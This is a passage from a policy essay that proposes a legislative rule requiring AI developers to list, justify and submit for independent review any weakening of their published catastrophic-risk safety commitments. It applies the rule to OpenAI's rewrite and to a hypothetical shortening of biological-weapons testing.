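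The antitrust risk would depend largely on what the floor covers. An agreement to delay releases until a certain date looks like a restriction on supply. An agreement that each developer will keep its own published safeguards, and explain any change to an independent reviewer, sets no price, date or limit on capability. It would be safer still if the reviewer decided whether a change was acceptable, since competitors should not have a veto over each other's products. Developers could avoid most of the risk by jointly asking for legislation. US courts generally protect such requests even when the proposed law would limit competition. A statute would also bind companies that would not have signed an agreement.

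### A workable rule

The objections and the examples together suggest a rule with limited aims. It would let developers weaken a commitment for a good reason and would stop them from being the only judge of that reason. A legislature could enact something like this:

1. **Fixed baseline.** The developer compares each new text with the commitments in force a year earlier as well as with the latest version, so that it cannot weaken a commitment in many small steps. It must keep every old version online. The rule covers any public document about how it limits catastrophic risk, whatever the title.
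2. **List of changes.** The developer lists every commitment it has changed and states whether each is stronger or weaker. If a change goes both ways, it lists both parts.
3. **Advance notice.** A weaker commitment takes effect 30 days after the developer publishes it. A stronger one can take effect at once.
4. **Reasons.** For each weakening, the developer explains what has changed, which alternatives it considered and what will replace the old protection. It bears the burden of proof.
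5. **Independent review.** A reviewer whom the developer neither chooses nor pays directly sees the confidential evidence, takes comments from the public, and approves or rejects the change within the 30 days. If the reviewer rejects it, the old commitment stays in force, and a regulator can fine a developer that acts as if it did not.
6. **Time limit.** An approved weakening ends after a year unless the reviewer renews it. The reviewer can make it permanent if the old commitment was simply a mistake.
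7. **Emergency exception.** If waiting would itself cause serious danger, the developer may act immediately. It must tell the reviewer the same day and the public within a week, and the exception ends after 60 days.

Two additions address objections that the seven points leave open. A developer may label a new commitment as a trial for up to a year and withdraw it during that time by giving notice, which makes ambitious promises less risky. The reviewer also checks each year which commitments the developer kept.

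The scope in point 1 matters because OpenAI's document for complying with the law covers models it has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally. Most of the safeguards OpenAI added in 2026 apply during training, so a rule limited to that document could miss them.

The reviewer's workload seems manageable. Zhu counted 230 weakenings in 12 revisions, an average of about 19 per revision. If each weakening took one person two working days to review, four people could finish an average revision in about ten working days. Anthropic's version 3.0, with 56 weakenings, would take them 28 working days. That is longer than 30 calendar days, so the reviewer would need extra staff or more time for a complete rewrite. A reviewer with too few competent staff would be worse than a slow one, because its approval would make poor decisions look sound.

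### The rule applied to OpenAI's rewrite

Under this rule, OpenAI could have done almost everything it did from August to November without asking anyone:

| Change | Direction | What the rule would require |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at Sol's level or above | Stronger | An entry in the list |
| Frontier training without internet access | Stronger | An entry in the list |
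| Safety review before a model moves to internal use or release | Stronger | An entry in the list |
| Safety documentation before continuing a training run | None yet, since OpenAI only argues that it "should" be a requirement | Nothing until OpenAI adopts it |
| Replacing the instruction to halt with a standard for continuing, if version 3 does so | Disputed | Reasons and review |
| Making the Safety Advisory Group's check optional, if version 3 does so | Weaker | Reasons and review |

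The 30 days' notice would hardly have delayed OpenAI, which announced the rewrite on 18 August and had apparently still not published the new text three months later. If the replacement for the halt spells out safeguards strong enough for a Critical model, the reviewer should approve it permanently, because the halt was meant to last only until OpenAI had written that standard. The reviewer would find the optional check harder to approve. OpenAI might argue that a board committee now does the same job better, but it would have to show that the committee sees the same evidence in time to act on it.

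The rule would have the awkward effect of turning OpenAI's announcement that it "now" requires monitoring into a commitment, even though the company learned how much computing power the monitoring takes only by trying it. If OpenAI later found that it could catch the same dangers with 5% of the computing power instead of 20%, it would have to prove that before cutting back. It could avoid this by labelling the monitoring as a trial. But a developer that labelled everything as a trial would have promised very little, so the legislature might need to limit how many trials a developer could run at once.

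### The rule applied to an invented weakening

Suppose a developer has promised that two outside teams will each spend four weeks testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons. A rival releases a strong model. On 1 March, the developer announces that one team will test its next model for one week, "to keep pace with the market".

The list of changes has two entries, the number of teams and the length of the tests, and both are marked weaker. The reviewer asks for the test results from the last five models. In two of the five, the second team found a serious flaw that the first had missed, and one of those flaws came to light only in the third week. The developer has not estimated the cost of any alternatives, such as starting the tests earlier in development. The reviewer rejects the change on 20 March. The developer can still release the model once both teams have finished,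 but it faces a fine if it releases the model after only a week of testing.

The same proposal might succeed with different evidence. If the second team had found nothing new in five models, and an automated test had caught every flaw within two days, the reviewer could approve the change for a year. The rival's release would still be a poor reason for the change, but the developer would no longer need to rely on it.

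The emergency exception would cover a narrower case. Suppose criminals are exploiting a flaw in the developer's current model, and the only fix is to replace it with the new one within days. Four weeks of testing would leave people exposed to a known danger. The developer could release the new model after one week, tell the reviewer that day, and let both teams complete their tests while the model was in use. After 60 days, the promise of four weeks of testing by two teams would apply again to the next model.
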